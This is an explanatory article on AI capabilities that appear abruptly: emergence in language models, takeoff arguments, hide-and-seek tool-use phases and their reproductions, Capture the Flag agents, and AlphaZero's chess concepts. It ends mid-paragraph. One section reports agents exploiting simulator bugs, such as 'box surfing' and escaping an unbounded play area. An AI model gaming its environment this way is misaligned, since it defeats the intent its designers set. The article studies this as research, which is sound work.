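# Abrupt appearance of capabilities in game agents, multi-agent reinforcement learning and image generators

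## What it means for a capability to appear abruptly

A capability appears abruptly when an AI system goes from almost always failing at a task to doing it competently over a small range of training time, model size or another variable that researchers plot progress against. The best-known reports concern language models, but there are similar reports about other AI systems. Simulated agents playing hide-and-seek began to use tools in distinct phases. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, learned many human chess concepts in a short period of its training. In one family of image generators, only the largest model wrote legible words.

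People outside machine learning care about cases where a capability appears abruptly because they seem to bear on how much warning the world will get of very capable AI. How relevant these cases are to that question depends on what the researchers plotted and what they plotted it against.

### How these systems learn

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Modern language models have billions or even trillions of them (Kendiukhov, 2025, *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*). The parameters usually start out random. Each training step runs the network on some data, computes how far its output falls short (the loss), and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A training run may take a great many steps, and researchers save copies of the network along the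 way, called checkpoints, so that they can later test what it could do at each stage. "Compute" means the total arithmetic that a run uses.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. An agent acts in an environment, often a game, and receives a number that reflects the outcome, such as plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. The network implements this rule by converting what the agent observes into a probability for each available action. After a batch of episodes, which are complete games, a training step makes the actions associated with high reward more probable, without anyone having to show the agent a correct move.

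In self-play, an agent's opponents are copies of itself, so they improve as it does. The agent wins half its games against its current copy throughout training, however strong it becomes, so researchers need a measure of strength that doesn't depend on those games. A common one is Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score.

A text-to-image generator combines a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, with a module that makes a picture from those numbers. Developers can enlarge either part alone, so a report that a "bigger" generator gained some skill is incomplete if it omits which part grew.

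### Three axes

Most discussion of sudden skills uses the word "emergence". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted the test scores of many language models against training compute and looked for curves that stay at the level of guessing and then climb. On one arithmetic test, the scores of OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models didn't rise sharply until 68 billion parameters.

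The threshold for arithmetic therefore depended partly on the model. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, another Google model, beat chance although larger versions of LaMDA and GPT-3 had not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that other researchers use "emergence" for any ability a model has without explicit training for it, whether or not it appears suddenly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) argues that some of the jumps may come from the scoring rule.

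The definition also covers only one way of plotting progress, against model size or compute, because it compares different models. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that "Scale is not the only axis along which an ability can emerge".

A capability can also appear abruptly over the course of a single training run. Zhao's standard example is grokking, in which a network gets its training examples right early on but starts to handle new examples only much later, and then quickly. Kendiukhov describes an analysis of 34 language models in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (word pieces) of training. The models became much better at using earlier text to predict what came next, and they ended up about equally good at it whatever their size. The sharp rise therefore shows up when this ability is plotted against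 training time, while a plot of the finished models against size would be nearly flat.

Anyone following the best system available each year plots progress against calendar time. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same gain. By that measure, a jump in the strength of chess programs in 2007 was worth a bit over five years. AI Impacts leaves out measures that start from zero, because any first gain on them would count as infinitely large. This is a large exclusion, because it covers direct measures of any skill that appears from nothing. The group argues that an important new skill would also cause a jump in some broader measure with a history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That is plausible for skills of great economic importance,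 but much less so for the skills that laboratories usually test.

A jump on one of these axes implies little about the others. If quality rises smoothly with model size and a laboratory moves directly to a model a hundred times larger than its last, the best result jumps from one year to the next, even though quality did not change abruptly with size. An agent may also improve suddenly halfway through training, but people who see only finished systems won't observe the jump.

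Model size can affect when in training a capability appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) trains ten copies of a language model at each of several small sizes, each from a different random starting point, and records when each copy first solves a simple repetition task. The time varied between copies, but larger models solved the task earlier on average. Some copies at the smaller sizes never solved it, while all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) offers a hypothesis that would fit these results. If networks need a certain amount of training to switch from a shortcut to a proper solution, and larger networks need less, then only networks above some critical size will switch within a fixed training budget. A plot of performance against size would then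 show a threshold caused by the limit on training time.

Because copies vary, a lucky or unlucky start can look like a threshold when researchers train only one model at each size, as they usually must with expensive models. This problem is especially likely in reinforcement learning. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, point to earlier work on Atari games in which results failed to reproduce when only the random starting point changed.

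### Linear and logarithmic axes

Even when the quantity on the horizontal axis is fixed, the shape of a curve depends on the axis's scale. Suppose an agent's test score rises by 20 points with every tenfold increase in training steps, from 0 at step 1 to 100 at step 100,000. On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width, the scores form a straight line and the improvement looks gradual. On a linear axis, the same scores look like a sudden jump followed by a long plateau, because the agent reaches 60 points by step 1,000, within the first hundredth of the graph, and gains the remaining 40 over the rest.

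A logarithmic axis can also make steady growth look abrupt. Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023) takes a model whose accuracy is 25 plus 0.3 times its size, which is a straight line on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, accuracy rises by 2.7 points between sizes 1 and 10 and then by 27 points between 10 and 100, which looks like a threshold. The example shows that a graph can mislead, but not whether the published ones do. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post that followed the 2022 paper, Wei redrew the arithmetic results on a linear axis and found that GPT-3's spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. Wei also defends the logarithmic axis as the natural one for size because developers scale by multiplication, as with PaLM's versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. That seems right for size, but it doesn't justify using a logarithmic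 axis for training steps or years. The width of a transition on one kind of axis should not be compared with a width on the other without conversion.

### Takeoff, and three claims about how skills arrive

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) calls a takeoff continuous if it stays roughly in line with what one would expect from past progress, and discontinuous if some project gets far ahead of all earlier ones. This matters for safety because, if each system is only slightly better than the last, people can find and fix dangerous behaviour as it appears, helped by AI systems nearly as capable as the one at fault. After a large enough leap, they may have to make the new system safe on the first try.

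Progress can be fast and still continuous. The same post gives the example of image generators, which went from poor black-and-white faces in 2014 to nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018 through a series of modest improvements. A slow takeoff could also be discontinuous if it came through surprising breakthroughs, according to a textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA. A report from the funder Open Philanthropy measures speed by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them.

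The post *continuous takeoff is a bad name* argues that the dispute over "continuous" progress is about how closely future progress will resemble past progress, and has little to do with mathematical continuity. The bend in an S-shaped curve is hard to predict from its flat beginning, even though the curve is continuous. A staircase is discontinuous, but anyone who has seen a few steps can predict the next. This criticism of the term is fair, and it also applies to single skills, because a skill can improve sharply at a point where people expected it to.

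People on both sides of the takeoff debate rely on general claims about how skills arrive. One claim is that skills improve gradually enough for people to see them coming. AI Impacts makes the historical case for this claim. Across all technology, advances equal to more than about ten years of earlier progress seem to be rare, and the group had verified only around five.

A rival claim is that skills can appear without warning as systems grow. Wei and colleagues take this view of language models. In a later post, Wei writes that researchers predicted some of GPT-4's losses from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but that other behaviours cannot be predicted even from models with half the compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, also states that managing AI risk is difficult partly because "new capabilities sometimes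 emerge unpredictably".

Ganguli and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that single skills may jump while overall capability rises smoothly. Their leading example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, where models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion model 8%, and the 175-billion model 80%. Yet language models' loss, averaged over a broad range of text, falls so regularly with size that developers use the trend to plan their spending. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where single days are harder to predict than seasonal averages, and they acknowledge that it is unclear when or why the jumps occur.

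Zhao sets out a simple model that shows how both could hold at once. Suppose that a network learns separate skills, the most often needed first, and that skill *i* comes up with frequency *pᵢ*. The overall loss at scale *s* is then roughly

loss(*s*) ≈ sum of *pᵢ* over all skills not yet learned at *s*.

Each new skill removes one term from the sum. If there are many skills and most are rarely needed, the total falls smoothly even though each skill appears all at once. The model shows only that abrupt skills can produce a smooth total, since it assumes that skills come in indivisible units, and much of the dispute is about whether they do.

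### Four questions for every case

A capability can appear abruptly within one training run, which is mainly a problem for the developers watching that run, or between successive systems, which is a problem for everyone else. Evidence for one kind of jump is not evidence for the other.

Whether a change is abrupt depends on how wide it is relative to that axis. GPT-3's improvement in addition looks sudden on a plot, but it spans a nearly thirtyfold increase in parameters. With so few models in that range, nobody knows the shape of the curve between them. Wei grants that testing more sizes might well reveal a gradual rise, but replies that there would still have been no sign of it in the flat part of the curve that came before.

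One question about an abrupt capability is whether some measurable quantity changed before the skill became visible. Zhao notes that in networks that grok a form of clock arithmetic, researchers can track the components of the eventual solution before the test score jumps. Such a measure is less useful if people learned to look for it only afterwards. An early change also does not necessarily allow a forecast. Wei and colleagues found that the loss on six tasks was already improving in models whose test scores had not moved, but they could not use it to predict the model size at which the scores would rise sharply.

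Abrupt gains differ in how broad the skill is. Among the examples Wei and colleagues collected, adding three-digit numbers is a very narrow skill, while an examination across 57 subjects is at the broad end. Models of around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on the examination, and models of 70 to 280 billion did far better. Arguments about takeoff concern competence across most of what people do, so a sudden gain on the examination is more relevant to them than a sudden gain in addition, even if the addition curve is steeper.

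## Behaviour observed during training, from the hide-and-seek agents

A team at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, and the agents went through six strategies in turn, most of which used objects as tools. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports roughly when each strategy appeared and plots progress against training time within a run. Anyone watching the agents play can recognise the skills.

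### The game and its reward

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with three to nine boxes, two ramps, and walls whose positions change from game to game. Agents can move the boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 time steps. The first 40% is a preparation phase in which the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the objects.

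In each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders get a reward of +1 if all of them are out of sight and -1 if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers get the opposite. The only other part of the reward is a penalty for straying too far outside the play area. Agents get no reward for touching boxes or ramps, so tool use can spread only if it affects whether hiders are seen.

The agents learn by self-play with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much any one update can change the policy. Each agent acts only on what it can see and remember, but during training the algorithm estimates the agent's future reward from the full state of the game, including objects the agent cannot see. When Baker and colleagues restricted this estimate to what the agent could see, the agents got no further than the third of the six phases.

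The word "autocurricula" in the paper's title comes from *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019). An autocurriculum is the sequence of tasks that competing or cooperating learners create for one another. Leibo and colleagues contrast the board game Go with an imagined one-player version in which the aim is to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution to the one-player game is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a learner that finds it has nothing more to learn. With an opponent, a good solution for one side is a new problem for the other. Leibo and colleagues claim only that the tasks may become steadily harder under certain conditions, and hide-and-seek became the best-known test of whether they do.

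### Six phases

At first the seekers learn to chase and the hiders learn to run away. While running is the hiders' only defence, the seekers see them much of the time, so anything that blocks the line of sight helps the hiders a lot. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders begin to build shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls during the preparation phase and locking them.

When the hiders have a good shelter, the seekers lose at almost every step, and chasing harder doesn't help. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers learn to move a ramp up to the shelter and use it to jump over the wall and into the shelter. After another 10 million episodes or so, the hiders learn to take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before the seekers can move. The hiders probably learn this quickly because they already know how to move and lock other objects.

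Baker and colleagues expected ramp defence to be the last phase. But after about 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp onto the box and ride the box to the shelter. This "box surfing" works because an agent can apply a force to itself even when it is not standing on the ground, and if it is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. The hiders responded by locking every box before the seekers were released, including those they didn't need for the shelter.

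| Phase | Team that gains | Total episodes | Episodes since the previous phase | Ratio to the previous total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing | Seekers | Early in training | | |
| Shelters | Hiders | 25 million | | |
| Ramp use | Seekers | 100 million | 75 million | 4 |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | 110 million | 10 million | 1.1 |
| Box surfing | Seekers | 380 million | 270 million | 3.5 |
| Locking every box | Hiders | After box surfing | | |

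The phases are spaced differently on linear and logarithmic axes. On a linear axis that ends at box surfing, shelters, ramp use and ramp defence all appear in the first 29% of the graph, and nothing new appears in the remaining 71% until box surfing at the end. The gap before box surfing is 3.6 times as long as the gap before ramp use. On a logarithmic axis these two gaps are nearly equal, because training increases fourfold before ramp use and three-and-a-half-fold before box surfing. Ramp defence closely follows ramp use on either axis. The linear axis is better for someone supervising a run, because each episode takes about as much computing time as the last.

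The long quiet stretch is the experiment's strongest evidence that a skll can appear without warning to observers. Somebody who stopped the run at 300 million episodes would have seen no new strategy for 190 million episodes, longer than all the earlier phases combined, and could reasonably have concluded that the agents had exhausted the game. The people who built the game thought so too. According to OpenAI's web page about the experiment, the researchers did not know that their environment supported some of the strategies.

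The number of phases depends on the details of this simulator as well as on how the agents learn. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems found unintended solutions, classes box surfing as the exploitation of a bug. It also reports that the playground had no boundary in the first builds, so the hiders could run away forever until the researchers patched the game. If the researchers had noticed the flaw behind box surfing as early, they would presumably have patched that too, and the published sequence would have ended at ramp defence, as they expected.

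### How sudden the changes were

The figures above show when each new strategy first appeared, and therefore how long the agents went between strategies. They don't show how long each strategy took to spread, so a skill that took a long time to appear may still have spread gradually.

Ramp defence is the exception, because the hiders had no reason to lock ramps away until the seekers used them. They must have learned to do so within the roughly 10 million episodes between ramp use and ramp defence. That is about 9% of the training up to that point and under 3% of the training up to box surfing, so the change is abrupt in the sense of a rise over a small part of training. No similar limit applies to the other phases, because the hiders could have spent most of the 75 million episodes before ramp use refining their shelters, and the seekers could have spent them gradually getting better with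 ramps.

The limit is rough even for ramp defence. Baker and colleagues separately report that their default model takes 132.3 million episodes to reach this phase, or 31.7 billion frames over 34 hours of training. That is 22 million episodes more than the total from the phase-by-phase account, a difference over twice the gap between ramp use and ramp defence. The two totals are separate measurements, so subtracting an episode count in one from an episode count in the other would give a meaningless width.

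The 34-hour figure works out to nearly 4 million episodes an hour. At that rate, 10 million episodes take about two and a half hours, and the 270 million before box surfing take almost three days. An engineer who checked the run once a day could easily have missed the period when the seekers could use ramps successfully and the hiders had no defence against them.

Besides watching the games, the researchers tracked how far agents moved boxes and ramps and how many of each they had locked, with separate figures for the preparation phase. These statistics change as the strategies do. For instance, hiders move boxes much more during preparation when they learn to build shelters. The researchers plotted three runs with different random starting points, both individually and as an average.

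The separate curves matter because an average can hide a jump. If three runs make the same jump 20 million episodes apart, their average rises in three smaller steps over 40 million episodes, and with more runs it would look like a smooth slope. Three runs are enough to show that the sequence did not depend on one particular starting point, but too few to establish how much the timing varies or predict when a fourth run would reach a given phase.

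As usual in self-play, the reward can stay flat while both sides improve, so object statistics also have to be used in its place. According to OpenAI's page, Elo can show that the current agents beat older ones, but it cannot distinguish a new strategy from a refinement of an old one. Object statistics are ambiguous too, because the distance a box has moved does not show where the agent took it.

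None of these measures gives advance warning by changing before the skill is visible. The number of locked ramps records ramp defence well, but it rises because the hiders are already locking ramps. Researchers also have to know which objects and actions to count. Before anyone had seen box surfing, there was little reason to log how often a seeker stood on a moving box.

### What the sequence depended on

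Baker and colleagues varied the batch size, which is the amount of play used for each update of the network. They measured it in chunks of ten consecutive time steps. At 32,000 chunks and above, larger batches considerably reduced training time but had little effect on the number of episodes needed to reach ramp defence. Runs with 16,000 and 8,000 chunks never converged.

OpenAI's page reports only that runs with the smaller batches never reached ramp defence "in the allotted number of episodes". Those runs might be unable to learn the skill, or they might only need more training. If they only need more training, the apparent sharp threshold between batch sizes of 16,000 and 32,000 comes from the limit on training time, as some thresholds in model size may.

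The sequence also required variety in the game. When the researchers randomized less of it, fewer phases appeared, and the hiders sometimes settled on simpler strategies, such as running around with a box as a movable shield. An agent can do well in a fixed layout with a routine fitted to it, but needs a more general strategy when the walls and the number of boxes change.

To test whether competition drove the tool use, the team trained other agents in the same world without it. These agents earned reward for reaching situations they had rarely been in before, a method called count-based exploration. They moved objects about with no evident purpose and built no recognisable shelters. The comparison relies largely on watching the agents, but it supports the idea that the agents' tasks came from their opponents. Agents also used tools in variants of the game where the hiders collected food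 as well as hiding.

To measure how much the agents had learned that was useful outside the game, the researchers devised five tests of memory, counting and object manipulation in the same simulated world. They trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each test and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents previously trained with count-based exploration. Hide-and-seek training helped only slightly, and on three of the five tests. When the researchers tested copies of the agents saved at successive phases of hide-and-seek, scores on the manipulation tests did not rise with each phase.

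That last result suggests that the jumps between phases were in narrow skills rather than general abilities. The agents could position boxes precisely enough to build a shelter, but with little further training they couldn't use this skill in another task. OpenAI's page attributes this to the network storing its skills so mixed together that further training cannot easily isolate one. Baker and colleagues also describe the space of strategies in hide-and-seek as bounded, so even an unlimited run would probably not keep producing new phases.

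### Reproductions

Later researchers have rebuilt the game several times, and their results show that changes in training can move the phases a long way.

The closest reproduction is in *SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced software for spreading reinforcement learning over thousands of processors. *SRL* used the same game settings, network and learning settings as the original. Its agents went through the first four phases in the same order and reached ramp defence up to five times faster in wall-clock time. The fastest version also needed fewer episodes, which Mei and colleagues attribute partly to fresher data. In a large distributed system, an update may learn from games played by a slightly outdated copy of the policy, and their software reduced this delay. If that is right, even the number of episodes before a phase depends partly on the engineering.

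The researchers then doubled the area of the playground without lengthening the game. With the same computing resources, the agents took almost twice as long to learn to lock the ramps. Doubling the batch size and the number of machines halved that time in one version of the system but made little difference in the other.

In ordinary self-play, every game begins from the same kind of starting position. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, also let games begin from positions the agents had reached before. Their method gives priority to positions where the agents' estimates of future reward are changing quickly or where the two sides' estimates disagree, on the grounds that there is still something to learn there.

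A chain of rock-paper-scissors games illustrates the benefit of letting a learner start partway through a task. The first player scores only by winning every round. With random play, the chance of winning ten rounds in a row is one in 3^10, or about one in 59,000. A learner that always starts at round one will almost never get the reward, but one that can start at round ten gets it a third of the time and can then work backwards to earlier rounds. The experience needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds instead of exponentially.

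The hide-and-seek experiment used a smaller version of the game with two hiders, one seeker, one box, one ramp and a single room with a door. The method often started games with the hiders already inside the room when they were learning to block the door, and with the seeker near the walls when it was learning to use the ramp. The first four phases all appeared, in the original order, with half the experience that ordinary self-play needed.

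In this version, a new skill could have little effect on average reward. The hiders' average reward per game rose from about −20, when they could only run, to about 30 once they could block the door. It fell only to about 25 when the seeker learned to use the ramp, then rose to about 40 when the hiders learned to keep the ramp from the seeker. The drop may have been small because the hiders were already learning to defend the ramp while the seeker was still learning to use it.

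Chen and colleagues dated the phases by the low and high points of this curve. This gives a clear rule for counting how much training each phase took, but it doesn't measure how sudden the changes were, because a curve that rises and falls gently also has low and high points.

A third reproduction is much looser. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, let the agents fly, rewarded the hiders directly for closing doors and windows, and raised the difficulty by hand through four levels. They report chasing and shelter building. In a comparison run without the levels, after 3.3 million steps the hiders had learned only to run away. This suggests that a designed sequence of tasks can speed up shelter building, but it is no longer surprising that an agent closes a door once it is rewarded for doing so.

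Kamal and colleagues present their agents as learning far faster than the original hide-and-seek agents, building shelters after 2.3 million steps compared with 25 million. But the 25 million are episodes of 240 steps each, or 6 billion steps in total. Even with the units corrected, the games differ too much for the ratio to be meaningful.

Yi Wu, a member of the OpenAI team that ran the original experiment, is also an author of both close reproductions. This is no reason to doubt them, and it may well have helped them get the details right, but they are less independent than work by three separate groups would be. None of the reproductions reports box surfing, so the only evidence for the most surprising phase comes from the original experiment.

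### Agents that already know what a ramp is

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, October 2026) used a different kind of agent in the game, one that runs on a pretrained foundation model. Such a model is a large network already trained on text and images from the web, and its parameters do not change during play. An agent sees the game through generated first-person images and acts by writing short programs. After each round of five games, it reviews what happened and writes notes for the agents in the next round.

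The hiders built a shelter by round 4, within about 20 games, and the seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10, within about 50. The skills appeared in the same order in 2019, when they took 25 million and 100 million episodes. Chi and colleagues warn against treating the ratio of these numbers as a measure of efficiency, because the 2019 agents started from random parameters and had to discover everything, while the new ones needed only to apply what they knew. The new game also differed in having one hider, who finished preparing before a single seeker took over. The web text used to train the model could also have included descriptions of the original experiment, which is widely known.

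With those reservations, the result suggests that the long waits in the original experiment were mostly the time agents took to discover by trial and error how to use an object. An agent with general knowledge skips nearly all of that. The phases still came in the same order because the order follows from the game, since there is no point in climbing into a shelter before somebody has built one.

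### Phases in other training runs

This pattern can also appear without opponents. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) studies a single agent that has to move towards a goal. Its policy stayed almost unchanged for long periods, then switched relatively quickly to a better one. The policies it passed through varied from run to run, and how the switches unfolded depended strongly on two experimental settings. The jumps in hide-and-seek may therefore be partly due to reinforcement learning in general, with the autocurriculum determining which skill is worth learning next.

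Autocurricula can also produce stages that emerge gradually. *EvoLMM* (2025) trains two copies of a model that handles images and text. One proposes questions about pictures and the other answers them, and nobody sets the difficulty in advance. The paper divides training into three phases, with boundaries at 1,000 and 3,000 steps. The questions are generic in the first phase, begin to refer to what is in the picture in the second, and require several steps of reasoning in the third. The paper describes gradual improvement within and across these phases, and the round-numbered boundaries look like a convenient way of dividing it up.

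*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "phase" to describe groups of environments, not stages of training. It trains agents that learn separately in many versions of an environment, with 50 random starting points, and sorts the versions into regimes such as stable and fragile coordination. It divides the regimes at the 60th percentiles of a success score and a stability score, so about 40% of the versions lie above each threshold however the agents behave. The resulting map may help identify which environments are hard, but it isn't evidence that coordination appears suddenly as an agent trains.

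Progress was less orderly in an earlier DeepMind project than in hide-and-seek. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes 30 agents trained together on Capture the Flag, a team game in which each side tries to carry off the other's flag. The agents saw only the screen pixels and game points, played each game on a new map, and eventually won more often than strong human players. Each agent's internal reward for events in the game also evolved during training. A simpler agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing.

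At one stage in this project, agents followed a teammate who was carrying the flag, but they later stopped. They defended their home base most often late in training. Scores on a test for following a teammate would have risen and then fallen, even as the agents' overall strength, measured by Elo, increased. In hide-and-seek, the old strategies mostly remained useful and the new ones built on them, so abilities accumulated in steps more clearly than they did here.

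Jaderberg and colleagues also used the network's internal activity to train a simple model to predict each of 200 yes-or-no facts about the game, such as whether the agent was holding the flag. Facts about the agent's own base became predictable first, then those about the opponent's base and picking up the flag. Facts about tagging opponents and the teammate's situation became predictable later in training.

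One unit in the network was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. The network already had this kind of information after about 45,000 games, spread across many units, but a single unit represented it clearly only at around 200,000. A researcher who examined only individual units would therefore have detected it about 150,000 games later than one who examined the whole network.

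## Internal changes tracked during training, from AlphaZero's chess concepts

The Capture the Flag researchers tested what information about the game could be read from a network's internal activity at different stages of training. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) did this on a larger scale, testing for about 200 human chess concepts throughout the network and across training. It also compared the results with changes in how the program played.

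### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's network receives a chess position and the seven positions before it. It produces a policy for choosing the next move and a value that estimates how the game will end. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, using the policy to choose which moves to explore and the value to judge the resulting positions. This procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, usually finds better moves than the policy does alone. Training uses no human games, and adjusts the policy towards the search's choices and the value towards the actual results of games.

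The network has 20 blocks in sequence, and each block passes 16,384 numbers, called activations, to the next. McGrath and colleagues trained it for a million steps, using 4,096 positions per step. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a checkpoint and began using the newer network to generate self-play games.

### Probes

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a concept from a network's activations, without changing the network itself. If the probe does well on new positions, the activations contain information about that concept in a form the probe can use.

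Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. It evaluates a position by combining scores that its programmers defined for features such as material (the value of each side's pieces), mobility and king safety. The researchers used these scores and the engine's total as concepts, and added 116 of their own, including simple facts such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

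The positions came from human games. Each probe for a numerical concept used 100,000 positions for training, another 30,000 for tuning and a further 30,000 for the final test. Probes for yes-or-no concepts used between about 50,000 and 100,000 training positions, split evenly between yes and no. The positions were the same for every checkpoint, so changes in a probe's accuracy had to come from changes in the network.

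The probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. A more complex probe might compute the concept itself instead of detecting it in the network's activations. The probes are also sparse, because a penalty during probe training pushes most of the weights to zero.

For numerical concepts, the measure of accuracy is

*r²* = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean).

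Suppose three positions have true scores of −2, 0 and 2, and the probe predicts −1, 0 and 1. The squared errors add up to 2 and the true scores' squared differences from their mean add up to 8, so *r²* is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. A perfect probe gets 1, and one that always predicts the mean gets 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers doubled the accuracy and subtracted one, so guessing gives a score of 0 and 90% accuracy gives 0.8.

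The first control, probes trained on the raw board, showed how well a linear model could predict a concept without the network. The second, probes trained to predict random numbers, showed whether 16,384 activations were enough to fit any target, even a meaningless one.

The researchers displayed the results in "what-when-where plots". Each plot covers one concept (what), with training steps along one axis (when), the network's blocks along another (where), and the probe's accuracy as the height of the surface. If the network acquires a concept suddenly, the surface rises steeply along the training axis.

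### When the concepts appeared

For Stockfish's total score, *r²* was very low early in training. It began to rise substantially only after 16,000 steps, exceeded 0.75 in the middle of the network by 64,000, and levelled off at 128,000. For many other concepts, *r²* began to rise at around 32,000 steps. A few concepts, especially ones about pawns, never became readable. Some, such as the number of pieces on the board, were readable from the start because they are obvious from the input.

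Some concepts, such as threats to pieces, were easiest to read in the early blocks of a well-trained network and much harder in later ones. The network may use this information for an intermediate calculation and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Probing only the last block would have missed much of what the network had learned.

McGrath and colleagues also tested which concepts best predicted the network's value output. Material came first, with its influence beginning at about 16,000 steps, and the network largely learned it between 10,000 and 30,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility mattered from about 32,000 steps. By 128,000 steps, the relative piece values implied by the network's evaluations were close to those taught in chess books.

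The network's opening moves also changed quickly. For the first 25,000 steps, the policy gave all 20 possible first moves roughly equal probability. It then began to favour the standard ones, including 1. e4, which advances the king's pawn two squares. The policy fully adopted 1. e4 within a window of about 10,000 steps. Black's four most common replies to it advance the c-pawn or the e-pawn by one or two squares. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, their combined probability rose from 20%, an equal share for four of 20 legal moves, to 80%. The network then refined its openings over hundreds of thousands of steps.

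| Change | Training steps | Share of the whole run | Ratio of end to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value output comes to reflect material | 10,000 to 30,000 | 2% | 3 |
| Policy adopts standard openings | 25,000 to 60,000 | 3.5% | 2.4 |
| Policy adopts 1. e4 | A window of 10,000 after about 25,000 | 1% | At most 1.4 |
| Stockfish's total score becomes readable | 16,000 to 128,000 | 11% | 8 |

The adoption of 1. e4 is abrupt by either standard, since it took 1% of the run and the number of training steps grew by at most 40% while it happened. The rise of the Stockfish score looks much more gradual on a logarithmic axis, where it covers three doublings of the step count. The percentages of the run depend on when the researchers chose to stop, and they call a million steps an arbitrary length. If they had stopped at 100,000, the adoption of 1. e4 would have taken 10% of training, although the network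 would have learned it at the same speed.

The change in openings is a shift in which moves the policy favours before any search. It also differs from learning to use a ramp in hide-and-seek, because a player who opens with an unusual move can still play competently afterwards.

### Whether material gave forewarning

Material began to influence the network's evaluations several thousand steps before the openings changed. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network first had to learn enough about the value of pieces before a good opening could bring a tangible advantage.

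The training method makes this plausible. Search uses the value output to compare positions, so while that output is close to meaningless, it provides little basis for ranking first moves. Once the value output begins to reflect material, search can find moves that win material. The policy learns to imitate those moves, which improves the next round of searches and games. This feedback could also explain why the openings changed so quickly once they began to change.

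Someone tracking material would therefore have seen a sign of progress while the network's opening moves still looked random. Material is an obvious measure to track because beginners learn it first. The hide-and-seek researchers had no comparable measure before box surfing. However, an observer couldn't have predicted from the rise in material that openings would change at 25,000 steps rather than 50,000, and the last third or so of that rise overlapped with the change. The AlphaZero researchers also didn't test whether the openings would still appear if a network were prevented from learning material, so the evidence supports a sequence, but causation is only inferred.

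### Why many concepts rose together

McGrath and colleagues describe the period around 32,000 steps as possibly "a critical period of rapid knowledge acquisition". The concepts are closely related, so their appearing together is weaker evidence that broad competence can arrive suddenly than the simultaneous appearance of 200 unrelated skills would be. Stockfish's total score is built from its scores for material, mobility, king safety and the rest, and many of the custom concepts describe parts of the same features. A network that gets better at working out which pieces can move where will improve on dozens of probes at the same time.

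The timings are also coarse. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, but they describe the concepts mostly at steps 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000. Two concepts that began to rise 10,000 steps apart could both seem to start at step 32,000.

Some of the levelling off may come from the training schedule. After 100,000 steps, the researchers cut the learning rate, which determines how far each step moves the parameters, to a tenth of its initial value. Probe accuracy for the Stockfish score levelled off at 128,000 steps, soon after the cut. The learning rate was constant before the cut, so it can't explain when probe accuracy for the concepts began to rise.

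### How the play changed

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, looked at games between successive versions of AlphaZero. He received 100 randomly chosen games from each pairing. He gave his opinions before seeing the study's quantitative results, but the paper doesn't mention hiding which version was which, so the comparison may not have been blind.

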